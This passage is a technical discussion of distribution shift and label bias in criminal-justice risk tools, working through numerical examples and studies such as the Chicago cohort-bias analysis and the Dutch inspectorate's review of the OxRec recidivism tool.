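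Importance weighting is a standard correction for covariate shift. The developer gives more weight to old cases of the kinds that have become more common, and less to the others. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, traces the method to work by Shimodaira in 2000.

Suppose a court's checklist can use the number of prior arrests but not age, so the court must flag either everyone with three priors or none of them. Of the 1,000 such people in its files, 800 are under 25 and have a re-arrest rate of 70 percent, and 200 are older and have a rate of 30 percent. Flagging everyone would be wrong about 240 young people and 140 older people, or 380 in total. Flagging nobody would be wrong about the other 620, so ERM flags everyone. But suppose that only 20 percent of new defendants with three priors are young and 80 percent are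 older. Each young person in the files should then count as 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of a case, and each older person as 0.8/0.2 = 4 cases. The weighted errors are 240 × 0.25 + 140 × 4 = 620 for flagging everyone and 380 for flagging nobody. Weighted ERM therefore flags nobody, which is the better rule for the new defendants.

In general, let p(x) be the old distribution of features and q(x) the new one. The risk of a rule in the new population is

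Σ q(x) E[loss | x] = Σ p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × E[loss | x]

The right-hand side is an average over the old population with each case weighted by q(x)/p(x), so the court can estimate it from its files. The equation holds only if E[loss | x], the expected loss for people with features x, is the same in both populations, which is guaranteed under covariate shift. The court needs the new defendants' features to work out the weights, but not their outcomes, so it can reweight without waiting two years to see who is re-arrested.

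If the checklist could use age, the court would flag the young and not the old in either population, so reweighting would change nothing given enough data. Reweighting matters when the candidate rules are too simple to fit every kind of person well. It also makes estimates less precise. Under a standard formula for weighted averages, the 1,000 weighted cases in the example carry about as much information as 308 unweighted ones, because most of the total weight falls on 200 people.

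The method fails altogether when some kinds of people are missing from the files. If a state begins to try 16-year-olds in adult courts whose files contain nobody under 18, p(x) is zero for them and the weight requires division by zero. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) extend the method to files in which some outcomes are also missing. They therefore assume that q(x)/p(x) never exceeds some fixed limit, a condition known as overlap.

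Without overlap, even the meaning of concept shift is unclear. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that earlier theory measures concept shift by averaging the difference between the old and new P(y|x) over one of the two populations. For 16-year-olds the old P(y|x) does not exist, so the average can take any value and nobody can estimate it. Chen and Xia instead pair old cases with new ones whose features are as close as possible, such as an 18-year-old with a 16-year-old, and compare outcomes within each pair. This measure is well defined and can be estimated from labelled samples of both populations, but some of the difference it detects may come from the two-year age gap rather than a change in the world.

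### What the features cannot reveal

A court can see a change in P(x) as soon as new defendants arrive, but concept shift may not change P(x) at all. *Explanation Shift* (2022) gives an example with two features that have the same distribution and an outcome that depends more on one than on the other. If the two features swap their effects on the outcome, neither the distribution of the features nor that of the outcome changes.

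In a court example, half the defendants might have prior drug arrests and half prior theft arrests. In the old files, the re-arrest rate is 40 percent for the drug group and 20 percent for the theft group. After a change in policing, the two rates swap. The mix of defendants and the 30 percent base rate stay the same, but the tool now ranks the two groups in the wrong order. Only new outcomes, matched to the defendants' features, would reveal the change. Ulichney and Coston's method is for use before any outcomes arrive from the new population, so they list a stable P(y|x) among the assumptions that observable data cannot directly test.

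Even when the features do change, we can't tell from them which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose a tool flags 60 percent of the defendants whom police will arrest again (its true positive rate) and 20 percent of those whom they won't (its false positive rate). At a base rate of 50 percent, it flags 40 percent of all defendants. A year later, it flags only 28 percent.

If the cause is prior shift, the error rates have not changed, and the new base rate b satisfies 0.6b + 0.2(1 − b) = 0.28, so it has fallen to 20 percent. If the cause is covariate shift, the re-arrest rates among flagged and unflagged people have not changed. Those rates were 75 percent and 33 percent, so the new base rate is 0.28 × 75 + 0.72 × 33, or about 45 percent. The 28 percent flag rate is therefore compatible with either a large or a modest fall in re-arrests, and the court has to use what it knows about the county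 to choose between them.

Once outcomes are known, developers can look for the cause of a model's decline by elimination. The procedure in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework* first checks whether a change in the composition of borrowers can explain a credit model's decline, then whether covariate shift can. It attributes any remaining decline to the model itself, which is consistent with concept shift.

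### Which kind is most common

Much of the research on robustness concerns covariate shift, partly because it is the main problem for images and text. A photograph of a dog usually contains everything needed to label it, wherever someone took it, but a spreadsheet row about a person leaves out most of what affects that person's future. In the checklist example, leaving age out of the files would have turned covariate shift into concept shift, because the re-arrest rate for people with three priors would have appeared to fall from 62 to 38 percent.

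In 2023 Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested how often this happens in tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. They used five datasets, three of them from the US census and the others on traffic accidents and taxi journeys, and trained 22 kinds of model in more than 86,000 configurations. To divide a loss of accuracy between the two causes, they used a method that reweights the old and new cases to a shared mix of features. A difference that remains on the shared mix counts as concept shift and the rest as covariate shift. Their testbed, WhyShift, includes these cases:

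| Task | Trained on | Used on | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Concept shift accounted for more than half of the drop in accuracy in 87 percent of the 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. (The paper's introduction gives the share as 80 percent.) Covariate shift was prominent only in the comparison over time. The models' rankings also changed from one shift to another, so a developer could not assume that the best model for the original population would be the best for a new one. The old data may be of little use in such cases, but Liu and colleagues found that even a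 small labelled sample from the new population helped a good deal.

More reassuringly for risk tools, the same study found that in the COMPAS data, a model trained on the largest group by race and sex predicted re-arrest nearly as well for the smallest group as a model trained on that smallest group. The relation between features and re-arrest seems to vary less between demographic groups in one county than other relations vary between states, although the labels are still arrests rather than offences.

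*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) is a longer version of the study that covers eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Concept shift is still the most common kind, and methods designed to be robust to shift do no better than ordinary ones.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks. Models lost more accuracy where the base rate had changed more, with a correlation of about 0.7, and the loss had no clear relation to concept shift. The conflict with WhyShift is smaller than it appears, because a base rate can change when either the mix of people or their individual chances change, which is compatible with any of the three kinds of shift. Gardner and colleagues also split their data differently, for example by type of insurance or disability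 status, while Liu and colleagues mostly compared places. Both teams concentrated on cases in which accuracy had dropped, so neither result estimates how common each kind is in general.

Accuracy is an unreliable way to detect distribution shift. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight business prediction tasks around the start of COVID-19 and classes half as mainly covariate shift and half as a mixture of covariate and concept shift. Accuracy was higher on the later data in six of the eight tasks, by 63 points in one case. This can happen when the new cases are concentrated in the most common classes, which are easy to predict.

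### What happens to fairness when base rates change

Suppose the tool has a true positive rate of 60 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent in both a northern and a southern district, and the base rate in each is 50 percent. Per 1,000 people, it flags 300 who will be arrested again and 100 who will not, so its positive predictive value is 75 percent. Prior shift then lowers the base rate in the south to 20 percent. The tool now flags 120 of the 200 people there who will be arrested again and 160 of the 800 who will not, so its positive predictive value falls to 120 in 280, or 43 percent.

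The tool has not changed, and its error rates are still equal in the two districts, so it still satisfies separation. But it no longer satisfies predictive parity, because a flagged person now has a 75 percent chance of re-arrest in the north and a 43 percent chance in the south. It no longer satisfies independence either, because it flags 40 percent of people in the north and 28 percent in the south.

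Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assume that each group's base rate may change by a different amount, while the distribution of features among people with a given outcome in a given group stays the same. They prove that any fixed tool then keeps its false positive and true positive rates in every group, so a tool that satisfied equalised odds before the shift still does.

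Independence is much more fragile. The share of a group that a tool flags is

b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

where b is the group's base rate and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. When b changes, the share changes by the change in b times (TPR − FPR). A tool that satisfied independence before will satisfy it afterwards only if this product is the same in both groups. A tool that guesses at random meets the condition, because TPR equals FPR. A useful tool with equal error rates meets it only if both base rates move by the same number of percentage points.

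By Chouldechova's identity, the odds that a flagged person has the outcome are b/(1 − b) × TPR/FPR, where b is the base rate. If predictive parity held between two groups before the shift, it will hold afterwards only if the shift happens to multiply b/(1 − b) by the same factor in both.

Asiaee and Aryan confirm these formulas on synthetic data, where the gap in error rates stayed near 3 points while the gap in the share of people flagged grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points. They also ran tests on real datasets, including COMPAS, but resampled the records so that their assumption held. The experiments therefore test the algebra but don't show whether base rates in real courts change in this way. They name recidivism as one setting where the assumption may be plausible, but the cannabis example violates it because the people police still arrest no longer have the same records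 as before.

They also propose restoring independence by estimating the new base rates from unlabelled cases and resetting each group's threshold. On synthetic data, this cut the gap between groups in the share flagged from about 11 percentage points to 2, but raised the gap in error rates from 3 points to about 15.

Covariate shift has the opposite effect. In the invented court, the group with more high scorers had the higher false positive rate, even though every score was calibrated. If one group comes to have more high scorers while the risk at each score stays the same, calibration survives but separation is lost. Concept shift can destroy both. A court that wants a fairness guarantee to last therefore has to predict which kind of shift will occur.

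Retraining does not necessarily help. Motta, Li and colleagues, in *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, simulated 2,000 loan applications in which approval at first depended only on income. They then changed the data so that older applicants tended to earn less and their age itself counted against them. The original model lost both accuracy and fairness between age groups. Retraining it to improve either one made the other worse.

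### Moving fair models between states and years

*Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) tested the transfer of fairness on real populations. The title refers to UCI Adult, a dataset drawn from a 1994 census survey and used in more than 300 papers on fairness. Its task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Only 12 percent of black people and 11 percent of women earned more than that in 1994, and the paper showed that the apparent benefits and drawbacks of fairness methods depended heavily on this cut-off. Ding and colleagues built replacement datasets from the American Community Survey, covering all fifty states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018.

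In one study, researchers trained an income model on one state, adjusted its thresholds so that it predicted high income equally often for different racial groups, and then applied it to the other 49 states. Accuracy and the gap between groups could each rise or fall unpredictably, and a model that had equal prediction rates in its original state often had unequal rates elsewhere. The effect of the adjustment also varied when the model was trained and tested within a single state, reducing accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and nearly 5 percent in others.

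Time made much less difference. A national model trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate each year to 2018, but the gap between groups hardly changed, with or without a fairness method. Ding and colleagues leave the reason open. The formula for independence suggests that national trends may have changed the groups' base rates by similar amounts over the four years, while states differ in ways that affect groups unequally. The period was also a mild test, because the economy grew steadily and no change in the law redefined the outcome, as has happened to some risk tools in courts.

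### Shift and injustice are separate problems

A shift can occur without injustice, and injustice without a shift. The grid gives an example of each combination.

| | Conditions not unjust | Conditions unjust |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | Snow keeps the same share of people from reaching court every winter | Police patrol one of two similar districts more heavily, this year as last year |
| Shift | A new university brings more young defendants to court | Police even out the patrols, and old arrest records no longer match new ones |

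The snow example is the case for which the theory of ERM was made, and the university example is one that reweighting can repair.

The earlier numbers illustrate both patrol examples. The two districts have the same reoffending rate, but their re-arrest rates are 24 and 12 percent. If police then patrol both districts equally and the re-arrest rate becomes 18 percent in each, a tool trained on the old records will predict a rate 6 points too high in the first district and 6 points too low in the second. This is concept shift, and a court that monitors its tool will record a loss of accuracy caused by the reform. Until someone retrains the tool, its predictions will reflect the old difference in policing.

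If the patrols stay as they are, the data the tool is used on has the same distribution as its training data. Tests detect no shift, and importance weighting gives every case a weight of 1. The tool still gives people in one district twice the score of people in the other for the same conduct, but a developer who checked only for stationarity would find no problem.

Something similar can happen when the labels are not in dispute. Ding and colleagues trained a model on 2018 data about 1.6 million people and tested it on data from the same survey, so there was almost no shift. It correctly identified 66.5 percent of white people who earned more than $50,000 but only 51.7 percent of black people who did. That gap of 14.8 points compares with 11.5 points in the 1994 data, which covered about 50,000 people. The years are not strictly comparable, because $50,000 was worth much more in 1994. Ding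 and colleagues attribute the persistent gap to social inequality that the data reflect, which a larger or newer sample does not remove.

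## Evidence that risk tools go wrong as society changes

The income models Ding and colleagues trained on 2014 data were only slightly less accurate on 2018 data. Arrests can change much faster. In Chicago, the major types of arrest fell by at least two-thirds between the 1990s and recent years, so a tool fitted to people who were young at the start of that period might be badly wrong about those who were young at the end. *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tests whether this happens. The paper defines cohort bias as a systematic difference between the arrests a model predicts for people born later and the arrests police make.

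### Two generations in Chicago

The data come from a study that began in the mid-1990s with a representative sample of Chicago children. Researchers interviewed the families at home over several years and later matched the participants to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. Montana and colleagues used data on 1,057 participants in two cohorts, an older one born between 1979 and 1988 and a younger one born in the mid-1990s. The outcome was any arrest between the ages of 17 and 24.

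They fitted models to the older cohort using two sets of features. The smaller set has six classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, whether the family received welfare, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the child's main caregiver. The larger set has 35 features, including household income, aggression and the neighbourhood's rate of violent crime. They then applied the models unchanged to the younger cohort.

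To check calibration, they fitted a straight line through the origin relating actual arrests to predicted probabilities. A slope of 1 means the predictions are right on average, and a slope of 0.5 means the real chance of arrest is about half the predicted chance. The second model in the table uses the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients to avoid fitting noise.

| Model | AUC, older cohort | AUC, younger cohort | Slope, older cohort | Slope, younger cohort | Overprediction |
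|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 6 risk factors | 0.726 | 0.669 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 89% |
| Lasso, 35 features | 0.730 | 0.712 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 56% |

The overprediction is 1 divided by the slope, minus 1. With a slope of 0.53, police would arrest about 21 of every 100 people to whom the model gave a 40 percent chance of arrest. Ridge regression and random forests gave similar results.

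A developer who monitored only the AUC could easily have missed this. The larger model's AUC fell by less than 0.02, because the AUC doesn't measure calibration. But the harm done by a wrong prediction depends on the person's actual risk. Montana and colleagues point out that a tool that ranks people perfectly can pick out the riskiest people in a group in which nobody poses a high risk.

The rankings changed too. Montana and colleagues fitted new models to the younger cohort and compared them with the old ones. On average, only 53 percent of the people in one model's riskiest quarter were also in the other's, compared with the 25 percent expected from two unrelated rankings. The researchers attribute the disagreement to social change, because models built with different methods and feature sets agreed much better within the older cohort, with overlaps of 65 to 98 percent. However, this comparison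 does not rule out chance. Models fitted to the same people reflect the same chance features of the sample, while models fitted to two small samples would disagree somewhat even if nothing in Chicago had changed, so the evidence for overprediction is firmer than the evidence for changed rankings.

### The same error in every racial group

One might suspect that cohort bias is racial bias under another name. Montana and colleagues repeated the test within three groups and found these slopes for the younger cohort:

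| Group | People in both cohorts | Slope, 6 risk factors | Slope, 35 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and other | 242 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Black | 386 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Latino | 424 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

In the older cohort, every slope was between 0.95 and 1.1. The models overpredicted arrest for the younger members of all three groups, and most of all for white participants, so racial bias can't be the whole explanation.

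Cohort bias can still make a model less fair between groups. The smaller model was nearly calibrated within each group in the older cohort. In the younger cohort, a score of 40 percent corresponds to a 24 percent chance of arrest for a black participant and an 18 percent chance for a white one, so the model no longer satisfies sufficiency. The groups are small, and random variation may explain part of this difference, but a court that had checked calibration by race when it adopted such a tool could not assume that the result still held.

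### A general fall in arrests is not enough to explain it

In a logistic regression, the intercept sets the general level of risk and each coefficient sets how much a feature raises or lowers it. If arrests had simply become rarer for everyone, only the intercept would have changed, and the model would be easy to correct. Montana and colleagues fitted the six-factor model separately to each cohort. The table gives the intercept and five of the ten coefficients.

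| | Older cohort | Younger cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.77 | −1.70 |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Family on welfare | 0.21 | −0.11 |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.50 | 0.45 |

The change in the intercept alone would divide everyone's odds of arrest by about 2.5, which is the kind of uniform scaling that prior shift produces. Sex and self-control mattered about as much as before, but having a single caregiver became a much stronger predictor of arrest, and having an immigrant caregiver went from lowering the predicted risk to raising it. Three of the ten coefficients changed by more than chance would readily explain (p < 0.01). Which coefficients change depends on the other features in the model, so the table is poor evidence about immigrant families in particular. It is better evidence of concept shift,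 because the relation between features and arrest changed by more than a uniform scaling of the odds.

Easier childhoods alone do not explain why the younger participants were arrested less. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) followed the same 1,057 people's arrests year by year and sorted them into three groups. Police hardly ever arrested people in the low group. At age 19, when arrests peaked, people in the medium group averaged about one arrest every three years, and those in the high group averaged 1.4 a year. The low group contained 74 percent of the older cohort and 88 percent of the younger. Adjusting for sex, race, immigrant generation, self-control and welfare made the difference between cohorts larger, and when a person was born mattered more than whether the family had been on welfare.

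Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same data that attributed the fall in arrests about equally to changes in behaviour and in policing. They had suspected that drug arrests, which are largely at officers' discretion, might explain the bias, but leaving them out made almost no difference. Adding census data on the participants' neighbourhoods at ages 9, 13 and 17 did not reduce the bias either.

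### How far the result carries over to courts

The Chicago participants are a sample of the general population, and police rarely or never arrested most of them. Court tools assess people already in trouble with the law, rely heavily on criminal history, and usually predict about two years ahead instead of eight. Perhaps arrests fell mainly among people courts would never have assessed.

Montana and colleagues tested this as far as their data allowed. They added arrests at age 17 or 18 as a feature and predicted arrests from age 19 to 24. The slopes for the younger cohort rose to 0.60 and 0.74, so the models still overpredicted by 67 and 35 percent. A version closer to a court tool used arrests from age 17 to 21 to predict arrests from age 22 to 24, and it gave similar results. The bias also persisted among people with very low self-control and among those the older model placed in the riskiest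 quarter.

The groups that Neil and colleagues identified suggest that the error in a court might be smaller, but not zero. The high group, whose members courts see most often, shrank only from 4.9 to 3.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But police arrested its younger members less often. Changes in arrest rates within the three groups, overwhelmingly within the high one, account for nearly a third of the cohort difference at ages 17 to 24. A tool trained on persistent offenders from the older cohort would therefore probably also overpredict, though these data aren't enough to calculate by how much. Montana and colleagues call for the same test on people with arrest or conviction records.

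The study also uses arrest rather than crime as its outcome, so it measures how well old models predict new arrest records. If half the fall in arrests came from changes in policing, so did roughly half of the error. This is still an error for a court that wants to predict re-arrest, but it does not show that the models were equally wrong about people's conduct.

Tools may not always err in the same direction. Many of the downward trends in arrests have since levelled off or reversed. A tool fitted to years when arrests were low and used while they were rising would predict too few arrests.

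### Zombie predictions

A court's own reforms can also make its risk tool out of date, as wider social change did in Chicago. Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, an article on bail reform, call the outdated predictions "zombie predictions". For example, when a county starts sending text-message reminders, people become less likely to miss court. But a tool trained on people who received no reminders still predicts the old, higher risk.

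Suppose that before the reform, 30 percent of defendants with a record of forgetting court dates failed to appear, as did 20 percent of defendants with no ties to the county. Reminders cut the first rate to 15 percent but leave the second at 20, because they don't stop people who intend to leave. The tool still reports 30 and 20 percent. A judge who detains everyone with a score of 25 percent or more will jail the forgetful defendants, whose risk is now 15 percent, and release those with no local ties, whose risk is 20 percent.

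A reform that works makes the old predictions too high, so this error, unlike cohort bias, has a predictable direction. This is a problem for reformers because many places introduced risk tools and services such as reminders as parts of the same reform. The error is also hard to confirm from overall figures. If a county releases more people at the same time, and the additional people are riskier than those it used to release, its overall rate of missed court dates may not fall even though each person's chance of missing one has. A better test compares people released before the reform with people who had the same score and were released after it.

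A low arrest rate among flagged people is weaker evidence of zombie predictions than it appears. In NACDL's figures, about nine in ten of the PSA's flags for new violent crime were wrong. Those flags could be zombie predictions, but violent re-arrest is rare at any time, and most flags for a rare event are wrong even when the tool is new. To attribute the errors to the reforms, one would need to know that people with the same flag had a clearly higher rate of violent re-arrest in the data used to build the tool.

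### OxRec: Swedish weights in Dutch probation

Time is often only one of several differences between a tool's training data and the cases it is used on. In the Netherlands, three probation organisations advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. From 2018 they used the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) in every advisory case. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), examines how well the tool suited this use. The probation organisations used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

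Researchers at the University of Oxford built the tool from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. It adds or subtracts a weight for each of a person's characteristics, such as age, drug misuse and previous violence, and converts the total into the chance of reoffending within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind, a chance below 30 percent counts as low and one of 50 percent or more as high.

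By 2025 OxRec's training data, which came from Swedish prisoners, were 16 to 24 years old. Dutch probation officers used the tool on prisoners, but also on offenders who had not gone to prison and on unconvicted suspects. Before adopting it, the probation service had the developers test it on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. This group had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners, but reoffended less. The AUC was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden.

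The comparison can't show how much of the fall came from the tool's ageing, because the country, the kind of offender and the years all changed together. The Dutch version also defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. In the Swedish data, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, but Dutch probation officers also counted volunteering and looking after one's own children. A parent at home therefore received the weight estimated for paid workers, although no Swedish data supported this. The developers named the new definitions as a possible reason for the weaker result.

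The Dutch test also showed that OxRec greatly overestimated the risk of reoffending. The developers kept the Swedish weights but reduced everyone's prediction by the same factor, so that the average matched the rate in the Dutch sample. This uniform reduction could not restore the lost AUC.

The Dutch model leaves out two characteristics used in the Swedish one, severe mental illness and migration background. The Dutch test had no data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the tool scores everyone as if they don't have it. The inspectorate points out that people with such an illness therefore get scores that are too low. The probation service left out migration background because using it would amount to direct ethnic discrimination. Instead, the tool gives everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for having a migration background, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners had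 one.

The direct effect of this absurd-looking number is small, because adding the same amount to everyone's total leaves the ranking unchanged and recalibration can correct the average. A more serious objection, from the inspectorate, is that the developers estimated all the weights together, so removing one characteristic affects what the others should be, and the proper way to remove it is to retrain the model. However, a model retrained without migration background may partly reconstruct it from neighbourhood and income, which are both in OxRec and which the inspectorate already regards as likely proxies for ethnicity.

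### The software errors are a separate matter

Most of the attention went to a different failing, which had nothing to do with outdated data. The probation service had put the tool into its software incorrectly, and nobody noticed for seven years. The software swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, so it overestimated the risk of people who had not been in prison and underestimated the risk of those who had. It also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner, and it used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the weight for drug misuse.

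The inspectorate estimated the consequences by simulating all of the roughly 2.9 million possible combinations of answers. It scored each one twice, once as the developers had intended and once as the probation service's software did. For general reoffending, the two versions put 21 percent of the combinations in different risk categories. The software's category was too low for 14.4 percent of all combinations and too high for 6.7 percent. For violent reoffending, the categories differed for about 6 percent.

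The 21 percent reflects the combined effect of the software errors and the two missing characteristics, so it would be a mistake to cite it as the effect of old data. The simulation also treated the recalibrated model, with its Swedish weights, as correct. If those weights no longer suit Dutch offenders, both versions have the same fault and the comparison cannot detect it. The figure is also not the share of real people for whom probation officers received the wrong category, because the simulation counted each combination once, whether it described thousands of offenders or none.

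### After the pause

The probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026. According to the justice ministry's response to the inspectorate, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), probation officers still assess the risk of reoffending, using a structured questionnaire and measures such as review by a colleague. The service had already corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025, and it intends to bring OxRec back after checking all the software and making the other improvements. The ministry also says nobody can now establish whether the errors changed any advice, because the advice always rested on a human judgement that cannot be reconstructed.

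The entry for *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list, dates from four days after the pause. According to the entry, the tool is "in development" and the Dutch validation is being repeated. In early March, the responsible minister answered written questions in parliament (*Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026) and promised an update in the autumn. He would not say in advance whether neighbourhood and income would stay in the tool, but said that the service would remove variables only if they led to unjustified distinctions.

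A new validation will measure how well OxRec's old weights work on more recent cases, but it will not replace those weights. To replace them, the service would have to retrain OxRec, which the inspectorate recommended doing periodically.

The pause did not cover three other tools, which Dutch probation officers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. One of them, STATIC-99R, is based on mostly North American data from 1957 to 2007. Its only Dutch validation used cases from 1995 to 2002 and did not check calibration. The inspectorate found no Dutch validation for the other two. The ministry considered a pause unnecessary. The inspectorate had found that the tools' software was correct and the risk of discrimination was lower, but neither finding shows whether their predictions are still right.

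### Keeping a tool up to date

Recalibration is the easiest remedy, and it works when risk has changed by the same proportion for everyone. Otherwise, a correct average can hide large errors. Suppose two equally large groups used to have re-arrest rates of 40 and 20 percent, and now have rates of 16 and 20 percent. The average has fallen from 30 to 18 percent, so the court multiplies every score by 0.6. The tool now gives 24 percent for the first group and 12 percent for the second. The average is correct, but the tool overestimates the first group's risk, underestimates the second's, and ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

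The Chicago slopes illustrate the same problem. The six-factor model overpredicts for everyone in the younger cohort, and multiplying all its scores by 0.53 would bring the cohort's overall slope to 1. But the model would then underpredict for black participants, whose actual chance of arrest would be about 13 percent higher than predicted, and overpredict for white participants, whose chance would be about 15 percent lower. Calibrating each group separately would avoid this, but the tool would have to use race explicitly.

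Recalibration requires little information, and the Dutch government already collects some of it. A government letter in 1848.nl's *Tweejaarlijkse Recidivemonitor* (2026) describes official reoffending figures published every two years. The latest cover 2012 to 2022 and include adults who had finished community service or probation supervision. Such figures can show whether the general level of reoffending has changed since 2011 and 2012, when the sample used to fit OxRec was taken. To estimate new weights, the probation service would need to link its own case files to later outcomes. The inspectorate notes that the service could have used the data collected since 2018 to do this.

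Montana and colleagues consider frequent updating the most straightforward remedy. They report that developers commonly leave tools unchanged for ten or even more than fifteen years. New York City used a tool from 2003 to predict missed court dates, without an update, until 2020. They say more research is needed on how often tools should be updated.

Even a newly retrained tool is somewhat out of date, because its developers have to wait for outcomes. A tool that predicts re-arrest within two years and is retrained in January 2026 can learn only from people released by January 2024. If it uses five years of releases, the average case is four and a half years old. If the next update comes five years later, the average case will be nine and a half years old by then. A county that has just started sending reminders will have no outcomes under the new system, so retraining at that point would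 reproduce the old predictions.

A compromise is to retrain on all the files but give recent cases more weight. Montana and colleagues suggest weights that decline exponentially with age. If the weight halves every three years, a case from twelve years ago counts for a sixteenth of a new one. This weighting makes estimates less precise. By the formula used earlier for reweighted cases, fifteen equally large years of files would carry about as much information as eight unweighted years. A faster decline helps the tool adapt to changes sooner but leaves fewer effective cases, and the best rate depends on how fast the world is changing, which the developers do not know in advance. Montana and colleagues say that any such scheme would need testing.

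Their most ambitious suggestion is to measure the social forces themselves and add them to the model as features. The failure of the neighbourhood data in Chicago is discouraging, and there is also a basic statistical obstacle. A city's overall arrest rate has only one value in any year, so data on 10,000 defendants from a single year are little more useful for learning its effect than data on one defendant. Developers would need decades of data, and the effect might change over that time.

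### Are judges any more up to date?

Montana and colleagues do not want courts to abandon risk tools. The alternative is for people to decide, and a judge who formed an idea of the typical young defendant in 1995 may still hold it. The researchers leave open how quickly judges, police and prosecutors notice that society has changed.

There are reasons to expect people to be slow to adjust. According to the inspectorate, Dutch probation officers often never find out whether the people they assessed reoffended, so they can hardly correct their estimates. They also heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. But people can take into account changes that a tool has no feature for. A judge who hears that the county has begun sending reminders, for example, can consider this the next day.

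Judges are out of date in different ways, so some of their errors may cancel out across a court system, though not for the defendants concerned. A tool repeats the same error in every case, as OxRec's software did for seven years. But a consistent error is also easier to find and correct. The inspectorate could run 2.9 million combinations through the software, but it could not test probation officers this way.

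The reply about judges is therefore a good reason not to assume that a court will make better decisions if it switches off an old tool. It does not justify leaving the tool unchanged, since the court could also update it. In the Dutch pause, human assessments replaced a tool with measured flaws, and nobody has measured how accurate those assessments are. The probation service could find out which is better by recording the assessments and comparing them with what people go on to do.

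## Labels that record what officials did

Courts check their forecasts against arrests, which are an incomplete record of offending. An offence leads to an arrest only if a victim reports it or an officer sees it, and police then find a suspect. If some people's offences are more likely than others' to lead to an arrest, the records contain label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs systematically between groups of people. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider label bias present in virtually every real use of predictive algorithms.

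### Equal conduct, unequal records

In the earlier example of two districts, 30 percent of the 1,000 people in each reoffend. Police arrest 80 percent of the reoffenders in the heavily patrolled first district and 40 percent in the second, so the recorded re-arrest rates are 24 and 12 percent.

For people with identical features, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the share of them who have the label. So if the features reveal the district, a model trained by ERM predicts 24 percent for the first district and 12 percent for the second. The model is perfectly calibrated in both districts when the developer tests it on held-out files, but its predictions underestimate the rate of the conduct by 6 points in the first and 18 points in the second.

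Recalibration does not solve this. If the court multiplies every score by 5/3 to raise the average from 18 percent to the true rate of 30 percent, the tool predicts 40 percent in the first district and 20 percent in the second.

Suppose instead that the developer removes every feature that reveals the district. Everyone now gets a score of 18 percent, and the tool treats equal conduct equally. But an auditor who checks calibration against arrests will find arrest rates of 24 percent in the first district, which is heavily patrolled, and 12 percent in the second. By that test the tool is biased in favour of the first district, and the obvious repair is to restore the features that were removed. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, warn that developers who try to correct a tool using only re-arrest data may make it more biased as a predictor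 of offending.

### Why more records do not help

More files would make the 24 percent more precise without bringing it closer to 30, because the records determine only a product:

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence)

The first district's 24 percent could be 0.30 × 0.80, but it could also be 0.60 × 0.40, with equally effective police in both districts and twice as much reoffending in the first. We therefore can't tell from this data, however much of it we have, whether the difference comes from policing or crime.

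Researchers who try to correct biased labels during training face the same obstacle. The method in *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) requires the rate at which bias changes labels in each group. These rates come from background knowledge or from a small set of cases that have both a biased and an unbiased label. If the algorithm has to learn the rates together with the classifier, several classifiers fit the data equally well, and some may be biased.

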